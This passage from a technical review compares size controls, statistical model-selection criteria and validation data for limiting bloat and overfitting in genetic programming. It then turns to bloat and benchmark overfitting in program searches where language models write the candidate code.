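Sambo and colleagues compared the race with four size controls adapted to limit evaluation time directly: double tournaments, operator equalisation, the Tarpeian method and death by size, which usually replaces the larger of two randomly chosen programs. The race produced programs with higher test fitness in all 24 comparisons, although the direct controls nearly always gave simpler programs. Evidently, penalising time can reduce accuracy, as penalising size can. But operator equalisation and the Tarpeian method also replaced the whole population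 in each generation, while the race replaced one program at a time, so in those 12 comparisons the methods differed in more than their treatment of slow programs.

Evaluation time should distinguish simple functions from complex ones most clearly when all programs are the same size. Sambo and colleagues therefore started the race with programs that all had exactly ten nodes. This significantly improved test fitness on five of the six problems. The starting size hardly affected the size of the final programs, so the gain did not depend on making them shorter.

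Other evidence suggests that the choice of complexity measure matters. Sambo and colleagues recount that Vladislavleva and her co-workers selected programs for accuracy and a low order of nonlinearity, the polynomial measure described earlier. This gave better generalisation than controlling size. When they kept accuracy as one objective and alternated the other between order of nonlinearity and size, they improved both size and generalisation.

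### The results side by side

The table below lists the trials that measured performance on unseen data. The Chemical-I and Housing rows come from Kronberger and show the share of test variation left unexplained. The two rows on six problems come from Sambo and colleagues and compare the best programs. The last three rows come from Mahler and colleagues, Bernstein and colleagues, and Gagné and colleagues, in that order.

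| Control | Problems | Change in size | Change in test error | Reference setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 250 nodes and 17 levels | Chemical-I | 1,543 to 205 nodes | 57% to 56% | Standard GP, no limit |
| Limit of 250 nodes and 17 levels | Housing | 2,207 to 227 nodes | 70% to 72% | Standard GP, no limit |
| Constant covariant pressure | Chemical-I | 1,543 to 31 nodes | 57% to 64% | Standard GP, no limit |
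| Constant covariant pressure | Housing | 2,604 to 34 nodes | 70% to 58% | Offspring selection, no limit |
| Triggered covariant pressure | Chemical-I | 1,543 to 97 nodes | 57% to 55% | Standard GP, no limit |
| Triggered covariant pressure | Housing | 2,207 to 83 nodes | 70% to 65% | Standard GP, no limit |
| Triggered pruning | Chemical-I | 1,543 to 105 nodes | 57% to 49% | Standard GP, no limit |
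| Triggered pruning | Housing | 2,207 to 64 nodes | 70% to 68% | Standard GP, no limit |
| Double tournament | Six regression problems | 42% to 89% smaller | Lower on two, higher on four | Standard GP, 17 levels |
| Race on evaluation time | The same six | 1% to 86% smaller | Lower on all six | Standard GP, 17 levels |
| Tarpeian method | Symbolic regression | Smaller | Lower on some, higher on others | GP without the method |
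| Two-objective search | One classification problem | Much smaller | Lower | Single-objective GP |
| Parsimony pressure, validation data | Binary classification | Much smaller | About the same | Baseline GP |

Every control reduced program size. Their effects on test error differed, and several controls lowered test error on some problems but raised it on others.

### Why the trials disagree

The Housing data gave opposite results in two trials. Kronberger's smallest programs had the lowest test error, while Sambo and colleagues' double tournaments made predictions worse. Different computing budgets probably explain part of the disagreement. Kronberger's runs created up to 200,000 programs under standard GP, and the reference programs grew to more than 2,000 nodes. Sambo and colleagues allowed 35,000 evaluations and limited depth in every method. Their searches were still underfitting when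 they stopped, so a control that slowed progress reduced accuracy.

The two trials also measured error differently. R², when computed as a squared correlation, ignores the scale and offset of the predictions. If the target is 50 + 10z, the one-node program z has an R² of 1 but may have a large MSE. A program judged by MSE needs extra nodes to get the scale and offset right, so a strong size control is more likely to hurt it.

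The strength of the size control also matters, but final program size is a poor measure of it. On Chemical-I, constant covariant pressure produced programs of 31 nodes that left 64% of the test variation unexplained, while triggered pruning with offspring selection produced programs of 32 nodes that left 53% unexplained. About 30 nodes were therefore enough for a better formula. Constant pressure may have prevented the search from finding it by keeping all the programs small from the start, although offspring selection also differs from standard GP in other ways.

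A size control has less overfitting to remove when the training sample is larger. In the earlier least-squares example, fitting ten constants to 20 training cases adds 50% to the expected error on fresh measurements. With the roughly 1,200 training cases in the airfoil data, it would add less than 1%. The increase in error for GP is larger, but it should shrink similarly with more data. The experiment by Amil and colleagues, where a heavy size penalty seemed to help, had at most 100 training cases.

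That experiment also combined very noisy labels with a simple true boundary, which is ideal for size control. The polynomial in Sambo and colleagues' trial has no noise, so extra code can't fit noise, and a smaller program can easily miss part of the true relationship. The pattern across trials matches the theoretical prediction about noise, but the trials also differ in nearly everything else, and none varied the noise while keeping the problem and the size control the same.

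A control can look better than it is, depending on what it is compared with. Kronberger's triggered pruning cut program size by 93% on Chemical-I compared with GP without limits, but only by about half compared with GP under the ordinary fixed limit. Most users already limit depth or size, so the comparison with a fixed limit is more useful to them. On Housing, the triggered methods beat that limit by only 4 to 7 points.

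### Controls with too few trials to rank

In these comparisons, double tournaments were tested on six problems, all by one research group, and size control raised test error on four of them. Covariant pressure and triggered pruning were tested on two datasets in one thesis, two-objective search on one classification problem, and size-fair crossover on two benchmarks. The main finding on the Tarpeian method is that its effect depends on the problem. Bucketing has no results on unseen data. Amil and colleagues used lexicographic tie-breaking in every setting, so their experiment cannot show its effect.

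Operator equalisation has more trials, but the drug studies and Trujillo's comparison on noise-free formulas disagree about its effect on test error.

Given the variation Kronberger observed on Chemical-I, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two controls would take more than 100 runs of each; the thesis used 30. More runs on the same data would not show whether a control works on other data. Testing that would require many datasets with different amounts of noise and different numbers of cases, and the same computing time for every method.

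## Trials of statistical criteria for choosing among programs

Users have to tune most size penalties for each dataset, but some penalties from statistics avoid this by measuring misfit and complexity on the same scale. The data then determine how much an extra constant or operator must improve accuracy to be worth including.

GP researchers tried statistical criteria early, but large comparisons are much more recent. Hitoshi Iba, Hugo de Garis and Taisuke Sato built a simple form of description length into GP in the mid-1990s. Kronberger, de França and colleagues (2026) note in *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions* that it had beneficial effects. Byoung-Tak Zhang and Heinz Mühlenbein published a method for balancing accuracy and size in 1995, which Azad and Ryan cite as evidence that controlling size can reduce overfitting.

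### Penalties on fitted constants

Many current systems adjust a formula's constants to the training data whenever they evaluate it. The statistical criteria start from the likelihood L, which is the probability that the formula, with its best constants, gives to the observed targets. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a known variance σ², then −2 log L is the sum of squared errors divided by σ², plus a term that is the same for every formula. Two classic criteria add a penalty for each constant:

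AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log n

Here AIC is the Akaike information criterion, BIC is the Bayesian information criterion, p is the number of fitted constants, and n is the number of training cases. Lower scores are better. With 100 cases, log n is 4.6, so the penalty per constant is more than twice as large under BIC as under AIC.

Users rarely know the noise variance, but they can estimate it from each formula's own errors. With 100 cases, an extra constant then improves the AIC if it lowers the mean squared error by more than 2%, and the BIC if it lowers it by more than 4.5%. With 1,000 cases, the thresholds are 0.2% and 0.7%. Unlike a fixed penalty per node, these thresholds do not depend on the units of the target.

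*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) points out that both criteria give the same penalty to two formulas with the same number of constants, whatever operators they contain and however often they use them. A GP search can therefore add sines or input variables without increasing the penalty. Even the extremely flexible sin(a·x) rule described earlier is penalized for only one constant.

### Description length

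Description length closes this gap by pricing the whole formula. It is the length of a message that would let someone reconstruct the data from a formula and the errors it leaves. As *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) explains, an optimal code for the errors has length −log L, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The usual formula for symbolic regression is

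description length = −log L + k log u + Σ log c + Σ [log(|θ|·√I) − ½ log 3]

The terms k log u and Σ log c give the length of the structure's description. A formula has k nodes and u distinct symbols, and naming one of u symbols takes log u nats. The c's are whole numbers in the structure, such as the 2 in x/2.

The last sum covers the fitted constants θ. The Fisher information I measures how fast the likelihood falls as a constant moves away from its best value, and 1/√I is roughly the constant's standard error. Each constant therefore adds about the logarithm of its distance from zero in standard errors, so a constant that must be precise adds more than one the user could round without harm.

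### Fractional Bayes factors

A Bayesian comparison uses the evidence for each formula, which is the probability of the data averaged over the possible values of the formula's constants, weighted by a prior distribution chosen in advance. An extra constant spreads the probability over more possible datasets, so it lowers the evidence unless it improves the fit enough. The ratio of two formulas' evidence is a Bayes factor. For large samples, BIC roughly approximates −2 times the log evidence.

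The difficulty is the prior. If a user knows nothing about the constants and treats all real numbers as equally likely, the ratio depends on an arbitrary factor. Fractional Bayes factors avoid this by using a fraction b of the information in the data to form the prior and the rest to compare formulas. The usual choice is b = 1/√n, a tenth of the data for 100 cases. Kronberger and colleagues add the structure cost from description length, which gives the score

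−(1 − b) log L + structure cost + (p/2)(1.74 − log b)

They also tried a simpler hybrid that adds twice the structure cost to BIC. The factor of two is needed because the likelihood term in BIC is −2 log L.

### Scoring a formula by hand

Suppose there are 100 training cases with a noise variance of 1, and the x values have a mean of zero and squares that sum to 100. The formula θ·x fits best with θ = 2, which leaves a sum of squared errors of 100. The errors add half of that, 50 nats, to the formula's score, leaving out the term that is the same for every formula.

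The tree has three nodes and three distinct symbols (the multiplication sign, θ and x), so encoding its structure takes 3 log 3 = 3.3 nats. The Fisher information, which is the sum of the squared x values divided by the noise variance, is 100, so the standard error of θ is 0.1 and θ is 20 standard errors from zero. Encoding θ takes log 20 − ½ log 3 = 2.4 nats, which brings the description length to 55.7 nats.

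One alternative, θ₁·x + θ₂, has a second constant with a best value of 0.2, which lowers the sum of squared errors to 96. Another, θ·x + sin(x·x), has more structure but no extra constant. Suppose it matches some of the noise by luck and lowers the sum to 94, with θ still at 2.

| Formula | Nodes | Squared errors | AIC | BIC | BIC + structure | Fractional Bayes | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
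| θ·x | 3 | 100 | 102.0 | 104.6 | 111.2 | 50.3 | 55.7 |
| θ₁·x + θ₂ | 5 | 96 | 100.0 | 105.2 | 121.3 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| θ·x + sin(x·x) | 8 | 94 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 124.4 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

Scores are comparable only within a column. AIC and BIC are both lowest for the sine formula because neither penalizes its five extra nodes. Under description length, those nodes add 9.6 nats and save only 3. The three criteria that penalize structure all rank the formulas in the same order, with θ·x best.

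### Choosing from the same Pareto front

Kronberger and colleagues compared the five criteria on 34 settings, with 100 runs each. Sixteen settings use data generated from known formulas, six come from engineering and twelve from SRBench, a public benchmark for symbolic regression. In the main experiment, a two-objective search evolved a population of 1,000 formulas for 200 or 400 generations, minimising both misfit and formula length. Each criterion then picked one formula from the search's Pareto front.

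All five criteria chose from the same fronts and had no influence on the search, so any difference in test error comes from the choice alone. This makes the experiment cleaner than most trials of size controls.

A statistical model estimated the probability that one criterion would pick a formula with lower test error than another, counting ties as half a win. For description length, this probability was 88.8% against AIC and 73.0% against BIC. Kronberger and colleagues treat description length as practically equal to fractional Bayes factors (51.7%) and BIC plus structure (51.8%). Fractional Bayes factors and BIC plus structure picked the same formula in 87% of comparisons.

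The most informative comparison is between BIC with and without the structure penalty, since the two versions differed in nothing else. Penalizing structure in the final choice of formula lowered error on unseen data in 68% of comparisons and raised it in 26%. In the other 6%, both versions picked the same formula.

Win probabilities don't show the size of the gains, so the next table gives the median test R² for some of the settings. R² is negative when a formula predicts worse than the mean of the targets would.

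| Setting | AIC | BIC | BIC + structure | Fractional Bayes | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman-1, 100 cases | 0.520 | 0.721 | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.947 |
| Friedman-1, 200 cases | 0.870 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.977 |
| Friedman-1, 1,000 cases | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Friedman-2, low noise (0.5) | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Friedman-2, more noise (2.0) | 0.515 | 0.738 | 0.905 | 0.886 | 0.899 |
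| Chemical competition, 711 cases | 0.175 | 0.668 | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.707 |
| US crime, 28 cases | −0.062 | −0.163 | −0.139 | −0.115 | 0.715 |
| Chemical tower, 3,136 cases | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.953 | 0.935 |

The structure penalty matters most when data are scarce or noisy. With 1,000 cases of Friedman-1, plain BIC did as well as the others. This fits how the scores work, since offsetting an extra structure penalty of 10 nats takes an 18% cut in mean squared error with 100 cases, but only a 2% cut with 1,000.

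On Friedman-2, description length also selected shorter formulas when the data were noisier. At low noise, they had about 20 to 30 symbols, close to the 22 in the true formula. The selected formulas tended to be slightly too short, especially with small samples. On Salustowicz, a one-variable benchmark whose true formula has 23 symbols, the scores that include structure were lowest near 23 symbols, while test error was lowest near 30.

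The trial's overall win probabilities call for caution because they depend heavily on two formulas, whose variants make up ten of the 34 settings. The penalty is also not completely free of tuning. Kronberger and colleagues left the symbols for constants out of the node count because this slightly improved performance, and a larger or smaller penalty on structure worked better on individual datasets.

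### Using a criterion as the fitness

Kronberger and colleagues found that using each criterion as the only fitness for the search gave worse results than using it to choose a formula from the two-objective front. Choosing from the front by description length beat searching on description length alone with a probability of 76%. With BIC as the only fitness, the probability was 62%.

Some losses were large, such as the drop in median test R² from 0.998 to 0.743 on low-noise Friedman-2. The learning curves suggest that the structure cost quickly filled the population with short formulas, which reduced diversity before the search had found anything better. BIC avoided this because it allows longer formulas, but it overfitted on several datasets.

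The description lengths support the view that the search failed rather than the criterion. In 22 of the 34 settings, the search that minimised only description length ended with a longer median description than the search that minimised both misfit and length. The comparison is imperfect because the single-objective algorithm kept only its best formula from one generation to the next, while the two-objective algorithm let all parents compete with their children.

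Direct pressure did less harm where short formulas were enough. On the SRBench apnea data, using description length as the only fitness measure raised the median test R² from 0.801 to 0.858. It also slightly raised the median on several other SRBench datasets, including vineyard, cloud and US crime.

Kronberger and colleagues also kept two objectives but replaced formula length with the complexity part of description length. This search produced shorter descriptions than the original with a probability of 89%, but it took more computation and did not improve test error (win probability 50.2%). Description length is still useful for choosing among the formulas on a front.

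### Why Bayesian fitness worked in another study

Bomarito and colleagues had better results using fractional Bayes factors as fitness. They tested this on the noisy sine curve described earlier, at seven noise levels from 0 to 1. They combined two kinds of fitness, plain error and evidence, with two kinds of selection.

Both kinds of selection are forms of crowding, in which a child competes only with a similar parent. In the deterministic form, the fitter one always survives. In the probabilistic form, a formula survives with a probability equal to its share of the pair's total evidence, so one with three times as much evidence as its rival survives 75% of the time. When plain error is used instead of evidence, the probabilistic form favors the better formula much less strongly. A formula with an error of 0.50 survives against one with an error of 0.55 only 52% of the time.

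With evidence as the fitness measure, the number of constants stabilized instead of rising throughout the run. Formula size peaked early and then slowly declined, and test error stayed roughly level after its initial fall. Probabilistic selection reduced overfitting somewhat even when fitness was plain error, but combining it with evidence gave the best predictions at every nonzero noise level. Without noise, plain error did better because there was no overfitting for the penalty to prevent.

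Two differences may explain why this search did not collapse to tiny formulas. First, Bomarito and colleagues gave every structure the same prior probability, so their fitness penalised constants but not nodes, much like BIC, the most successful single fitness in the trial by Kronberger and colleagues. Second, their search used crowding, which preserves diversity. Nobody has tested which difference matters more, and the evidence comes from one simple curve. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it estimates the Bayesian evidence for each formula by repeated random sampling.

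### When the assumptions are wrong

The Tower data, which record temperatures, flows and pressures in a distillation tower, were the main exception to the pattern. AIC did best there, leaving 4.2% of the test variation unexplained, compared with 6.5% for description length. Kronberger and colleagues could not make the search overfit even with longer formulas and more generations.

They suspect the way the data were prepared. The measurements form a time series that was shuffled before being split into training and test data. Readings taken close together tend to share the same fluctuations, so a formula that fits those fluctuations in the training data will also fit them in neighbouring test cases. The likelihood, however, assumes independent errors. If this explanation is right, the test data were not really unseen, and the longer formulas might lose their advantage on later readings from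 the same tower.

*Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that the usual justification for BIC and description length assumes that one of the candidate formulas, with its noise model, describes the true source of the data. With most real data, every candidate may be an approximation. The paper's remedy changes how the system fits constants, so users can combine it with any of these criteria.

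### Other comparisons

Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested the criteria without running GP. For each of seven known formulas, they generated 100 noisy training points. They then replaced random parts of the true formula with random subtrees until they had 100 altered versions that fitted the training data better than the original. A good criterion should still rank the true formula near the top.

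| Criterion | Average rank of the true formula |
|---|---|
| Description length | 5.1 |
| BIC | 6.0 |
| AIC with small-sample correction | 7.4 |
| AIC | 8.9 |
| Bootstrap estimate of error | 31.7 |
| Training error | 61.7 |

The formulas ranked highest by description length also had the lowest or nearly the lowest test error on six of the seven problems. On the seventh, the highest-ranked formulas were too simple to capture the shape of the target. The bootstrap method refits each formula to 200 artificial datasets and raises its estimated error if the predictions follow the added noise. It found formulas that predicted well on several problems, but it often ranked the true formula low and took far more computation.

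This design favours criteria that penalise size. Most of the altered formulas replace part of the true formula with a larger random subtree, so the true formula is usually among the shorter candidates. Soltani and colleagues also gave AIC, BIC and description length the true noise level, which a user would not know, and they tested only one noise level.

Fitria Ramlan and co-workers reached a less favourable conclusion in 2026. According to Soltani and colleagues, Ramlan's group ran GP on 20 real datasets and compared training error, AIC, BIC, description length and the score used by PySR, a popular symbolic regression program. No criterion was reliable on all the datasets. Criteria that stressed accuracy often selected overfitted programs, and those that stressed simplicity often selected underfitted ones.

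The three studies disagree even though they share an author, Gabriel Kronberger. The use of real data alone can't explain the disagreement, because the SRBench datasets come from the same public collection as Ramlan's, where criteria that penalized program structure usually did well. Soltani and colleagues suggest that wrong assumptions about the errors or a different way of producing candidates may be responsible, but they leave the question open. The advantage of description length is well supported when the noise matches its assumptions and much less certain otherwise.

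### Structural risk minimisation in practice

Structural risk minimisation, which penalises a formula according to the VC dimension of its class, has also done well in trials. Soltani and colleagues report that in 2011 José Montaña and co-workers found it gave better predictions than AIC and BIC on almost all of their synthetic problems. In 2016, Qi Chen and co-workers found that it gave much better predictions on unseen data and smaller formulas. But they compared it only with choosing the formula that had the lowest training error, which is the weakest alternative in the comparison by Soltani and colleagues.

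The method also requires the VC dimension of each formula. Kronberger and colleagues regard calculating it as an unsolved problem for trees with nonlinear operators and fitted constants, despite several proposed approximations. The good results therefore support particular approximate penalties, but the theoretical guarantee does not apply to them.

### Penalising variable outputs

Azad and Ryan tried a simpler statistic, the variance of a formula's outputs on the training data. They rejected any formula whose outputs varied more than the targets, and otherwise used the selection rule described earlier, which weighs error against variance. They compared this method with standard GP on four real regression problems, running each method 500 times and using 70% of the data for training.

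Test scores improved on the Dow Chemical, toxicity and bioavailability data, but both test and training scores were worse on concrete strength. Formulas were about the same size as in standard GP on all four problems, so smaller formulas cannot explain the gains. A more likely explanation is that penalising variance pulls predictions towards their average, which helps when a formula exaggerates chance patterns but causes underfitting when the target really varies that much.

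Azad and Ryan also ran the same rule with node count in place of variance. Formulas became much smaller on three problems, but test scores beat those of standard GP on only one. This is weak evidence against penalising size, because the rule adds node count directly to error. If the rule used the raw mean squared error, a single node would outweigh the error on the Dow Chemical data, which was about 0.1, and node counts would hardly matter on the toxicity data, where the error was about 4 million. Toxicity was the problem on which formulas did not become much smaller. Variance does not have this flaw, since it is in the same units as squared error.

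### Choosing with validation data

Validation data require no assumption about the form of the noise. Gagné and colleagues used them to choose the final program on six classification datasets. They tested validation both alone and with lexicographic parsimony pressure, which uses size only to break ties. They ran each method 100 times, and the versions with validation held back a third of the training data. The table shows average test error.

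| Dataset | Baseline | Validation | Tie-breaking by size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Contraceptive choice | 31.2% | 32.5% | 31.7% | 32.1% |
| German credit | 29.3% | 29.5% | 29.1% | 29.6% |
| Ionosphere | 10.5% | 11.3% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Diabetes | 25.2% | 25.2% | 24.7% | 25.1% |
| Spam | 13.6% | 13.9% | 14.2% | 13.9% |

No method was clearly more accurate than the others, but the differences in tree size were much larger. On German credit, trees averaged 175 nodes at baseline, 142 with tie-breaking, 78 with validation and 55 with both. On breast cancer, using both reduced trees from 83 nodes to fewer than seven. A rule that acts only on ties can have a substantial effect because ties are common in classification, where n cases allow only n + 1 possible error rates.

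Validation error also underestimated test error. On the ionosphere data, the chosen programs averaged 7.5% error on the validation data and 11.3% on the test data. To reduce the chance of picking a program that had merely been lucky, Gagné and colleagues validated only the programs on the Pareto front for training error and size, but they did this in each of 100 generations. With about 100 validation cases, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so some of the many candidates were bound to have validation errors well below their true error rates.

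In *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, Žegklitz and Pošík (2015) found a clearer disadvantage to using validation data. They used grammatical evolution, a form of GP that builds each formula from a list of numbers by following grammar rules. They ran each method 96 times on six datasets, and the versions with validation set aside half of the training data for it. Standard GP, which used all the training data both to evolve programs and to choose among them, was best or tied for best on every dataset.

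Choosing programs by validation error tied with standard GP on four datasets and did significantly worse on two. On one of those two, which required separating a cluster of points from a ring around it, median test error was 9.4%, compared with 5.5% for standard GP. Standard GP's training error on this task was 5.4%, so there was no overfitting for validation to reduce.

Žegklitz and Pošík also tried using the validation data in the fitness function, by penalising the difference between training and validation error. This did significantly worse than standard GP on four datasets. The penalty can favour programs that are equally bad on both sets, since a formula with 40% error on each is not penalised. Adding validation data to methods that sample the training cases at random helped significantly only once, on forest fire data. Random sampling itself also did badly, unlike in the drug experiments.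 On breast cancer data, using a single training case per generation raised median test error from 8% to 31%.

### When holding back data costs more than it gains

The least-squares formula used earlier gives a rough idea of the trade-off in holding back cases for validation. Suppose the true relationship needs five constants and there are 100 cases. A formula with the right five terms has an expected error on fresh measurements of 1.05σ² when fitted to all the cases, and 1.10σ² when half are held back. If GP would otherwise return a formula with 20 constants, fitted to all the cases, the expected error would be 1.20σ², so validation that led to the five-term formula would reduce the error. If GP would otherwise return one with seven constants, the expected error would be 1.07σ², and validation would increase it.

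The break-even point is ten constants, twice the number needed. Holding back a third of the data lowers it to seven and a half. With 1,000 cases, the largest of these differences falls to about 2%, so holding back data does little harm.

This calculation overstates the benefit of validation, because it assumes that the user always picks the right formula and that GP finds it as easily with half the data. Holding back data is therefore a poor choice when there are few cases and the search is still underfitting, or when a tight limit already keeps programs small. It is most useful when there are many cases and long runs overfit badly. Refitting the chosen formula's constants to all the data recovers some of the loss, but cannot recover a structure the search missed.

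Other approaches try to learn from the held-back cases during the search, so that less training data is lost. *Validation Sets, Genetic Programming and Generalisation* proposes letting validation results influence both fitness and which programs survive. The search can then overfit the validation cases too, as can happen with Kronberger's pruning on validation data.

Description length and the related criteria use every case for training, but they depend on a suitable model of the noise. None of these trials compared these criteria with validation data on the same Pareto fronts. A criterion that penalizes program structure is probably the better choice when there are a few dozen cases with roughly independent errors. Validation data are safer when there are thousands of cases and the noise distribution is unknown, provided the user splits time series by date without shuffling them first.

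## Bloat and overfitting when language models write the programs

In a newer kind of evolutionary search, a language model writes the new programs, replacing random crossover and mutation. FunSearch (January 2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025) made this approach well known. The user supplies a starting program and a scoring program. In each round, the system puts one or more good programs into a prompt, usually with their scores, and asks the model for a better version. The scoring program runs the new version, and the system decides whether to keep it.

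The candidates are usually ordinary Python or C++ code, so researchers measure their size in lines or tokens. Most are procedures for a whole class of problems, such as packing items into bins, rather than formulas fitted to a table of data. For these procedures, unseen data means new problems.

### Why these programs can still grow

Removal bias and crossover bias can't explain growth here, because both depend on the subtrees that random crossover swaps. Inactive code should also protect a program less, because a language model has the whole program in its prompt and does not edit it at random. Given x + (x − x)(x·x + 3), it may return x.

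According to the counting argument, populations drift towards long programs because there are more of them. This drift requires changes that can reach many different programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested how many a language model reaches without selection. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mutate small programs for steering an agent on a grid, 300 times in a row, and accepted every valid result. Over 150 chains, the median chain visited only about ten program structures, while random subtree mutation with a depth limit of four visited about 143. A search confined to ten structures has little room to drift, although the experiment did not measure program size.

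The size-evolution equation also needs an extra term, because it assumes that crossover leaves the mean size unchanged. Suppose each child has one parent, and the model changes the size of a program of size ℓ by g(ℓ) on average. Then

E[μ(t+1) − μ(t)] = Σ ℓ · (p(ℓ, t) − Φ(ℓ, t)) + Σ p(ℓ, t) · g(ℓ)

Programs can now grow even when selection does not favour longer ones. If the model adds 5% to a program's length at each rewrite, the program is 2.7 times as long after 20 rewrites. Selection can also add to this growth when longer programs score better.

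### Longer code with repeated prompting

Van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Code Evolution Graphs* that code tends to lengthen during these searches. They analysed programs from three systems. LLaMEA keeps one program and generates one new version at a time, and LLaMEA-HPO also tunes each program's constants. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) keeps four programs and generates 20 new ones per round. The tasks were to write optimisation algorithms for 24 mathematical test functions, rules for packing bins, and rules that guide a search for short routes between cities. On the test functions, they compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o.

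Token counts rose consistently in the code from the LLaMEA systems, most clearly with GPT-4o. More complex programs tended to score better on the test functions and bin packing but worse on the route problem. LLaMEA-HPO came close to the best possible routes within 20 evaluations and did not improve after that, so any later growth in those runs was bloat in the strict sense.

Like the correlations from tree-based GP, these do not establish cause. The scores also come from the benchmark that guided the search, so a lower score for complex code shows that the extra code did not help on that benchmark, but it is not evidence of overfitting.

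### Limiting length in the prompt

In *LLM-Meta-SR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a size control by removing it. Their system evolves Python functions that act as selection operators, the rules GP uses to choose parents. It scores each operator by running ordinary tree-based symbolic regression with it on four datasets and averaging the R² on the 20% of each dataset held out from training. Each search maintains a population of 20 operators for 20 generations.

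To control size, the prompt sets a limit of 30 lines. Models do not always keep to it, so the survival rule compares operators on both score and number of lines. An operator loses points for every rival that is at least as good on both, and it loses more when the rival's code is similar to its own.

The table compares searches with and without this control. None of the searches used the system's other main feature, which pairs operators that do well on different datasets. Some prompts included expert advice on what makes a good selection operator. Each value is the median of three runs, except the one for GPT-4.1 Mini without advice or size control, where only one run finished within 24 hours.

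| Model | Expert advice | With size control: lines | Score | Without: lines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 43 | 0.84 | 80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 41 | 0.75 | 222 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 50 | 0.85 | 124 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 36 | 0.81 | 211 | 0.80 |

Without size control, code was about two to six times as long, but the score changed by at most 0.01. This agrees with the trials in tree-based GP, where size controls shrank programs much more than they changed accuracy. Expert advice affected the score far more than size control did. The comparison of searches with and without size control does not fully isolate the effect of length, because those without it also used a simpler survival rule, in which new operators replace all the old ones except the best.

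The longer code also used considerably more tokens, and providers charge by the token. Most of the computing time went on the regression runs, which took hundreds of seconds per operator, while the language model was comparatively fast.

Across 116 other datasets, the best operator, called Omni, gave significantly better test scores than tournaments of seven programs on 73 and worse ones on 8. That comparison did not include operators evolved without size control, so it does not show whether shorter operators generalise better.

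### Late gains that tuning can match

Programs grew much less in the 121 runs that Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the set covered four search systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical constructions, such as placing points so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible. The other ten came from programming contests.

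On the mathematical tasks, the best program grew to a median of 1.33 times its starting length, with 1.70 times as many numerical constants. In the contest runs, the programs started long and their length barely changed.

Growth may have been modest partly because few changes built on one another. The median chain from the starting program to the final best program had six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest tasks. Growth of 33% over six steps is about 5% a step, which over 50 steps would make a program about 11 times as long. The model also often restored lines it had deleted, which wastes computation without making programs longer. In the median run, about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same chain.

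Pelleriti and colleagues then asked how much of the later progress needed new code. They took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and had a language model list up to eight constants worth tuning. Bayesian optimisation, a standard tuning method, tried 24 combinations of values without changing the rest of the code. This improved 22 of 36 programs. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. The largest gain was on the triangle task, where tuning raised the score to 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full run.

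The goal in these tasks is a single good construction, and a higher score is a real improvement. There is no unseen data, so the result is evidence about bloat but not about overfitting. If an earlier program can reach the same score with better constants, the code added later was unnecessary for that score. But Pelleriti and colleagues did not compare the lengths of the tuned and final programs, so the amount of unnecessary code is unknown.

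A symbolic regression search can similarly reject a good structure because its constants are poor. Systems that tune the constants at every evaluation avoid this problem.

### Overfitting to benchmark problems

A rule for packing bins can depend on peculiarities of the benchmark problems, such as their item sizes, even though, unlike a formula in symbolic regression, it has no noisy data points to fit. Adding more problems of the same type does not prevent this dependence.

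In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared five hand-designed bin-packing rules with five that language models had evolved, using 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Items arrive one at a time, and the rule must place each in a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch and two from the work that introduced EoH.

Best Fit, a hand-designed rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, came first overall. It had the best or equal best average on all but two datasets. One of the three FunSearch rules came second. Another won outright on one dataset but ranked eighth of ten overall. The third, evolved on item sizes from a Weibull distribution, had the worst average on every dataset.

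Code length does not explain these results. The FunSearch rule that came second is a long list of if-then statements, the longest of the five evolved rules. The rule that did worst takes only a few lines. Five programs are too few to establish a pattern, but this is another case in which the shorter program did not perform better.

More recent results are better, and they show that programs written by language models need not do poorly on new problems. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a search in which language model agents design and run experiments as well as write programs. On a standard set of unseen bin-packing problems, its rules used 2.9% to 4.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum, depending on which of three models wrote them. A FunSearch rule used 5.3% more than the minimum, and Best Fit used 5.8% more.

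Another remedy is to change the problems during the search. *RAISE* (2026) scores rules on a growing set of problems that the system selects for their difficulty. It uses the average score because a few unusual problems could otherwise determine which rules survive. *MOSAIC* (2026) evolves problems together with a collection of rules that each specialise in some of them.

### A fault that four datasets concealed

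Omni, the best operator from LLM-Meta-SR, contained a bug that had no effect on the four datasets used in the search. Omni chooses half of the parents by their error on small subsets of the training cases. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, 25 of the 50 subsets are consecutive blocks of seven cases, so the last block is empty if there are 168 training cases or fewer. When a block is empty, Omni picks the smallest formula, however inaccurate it is.

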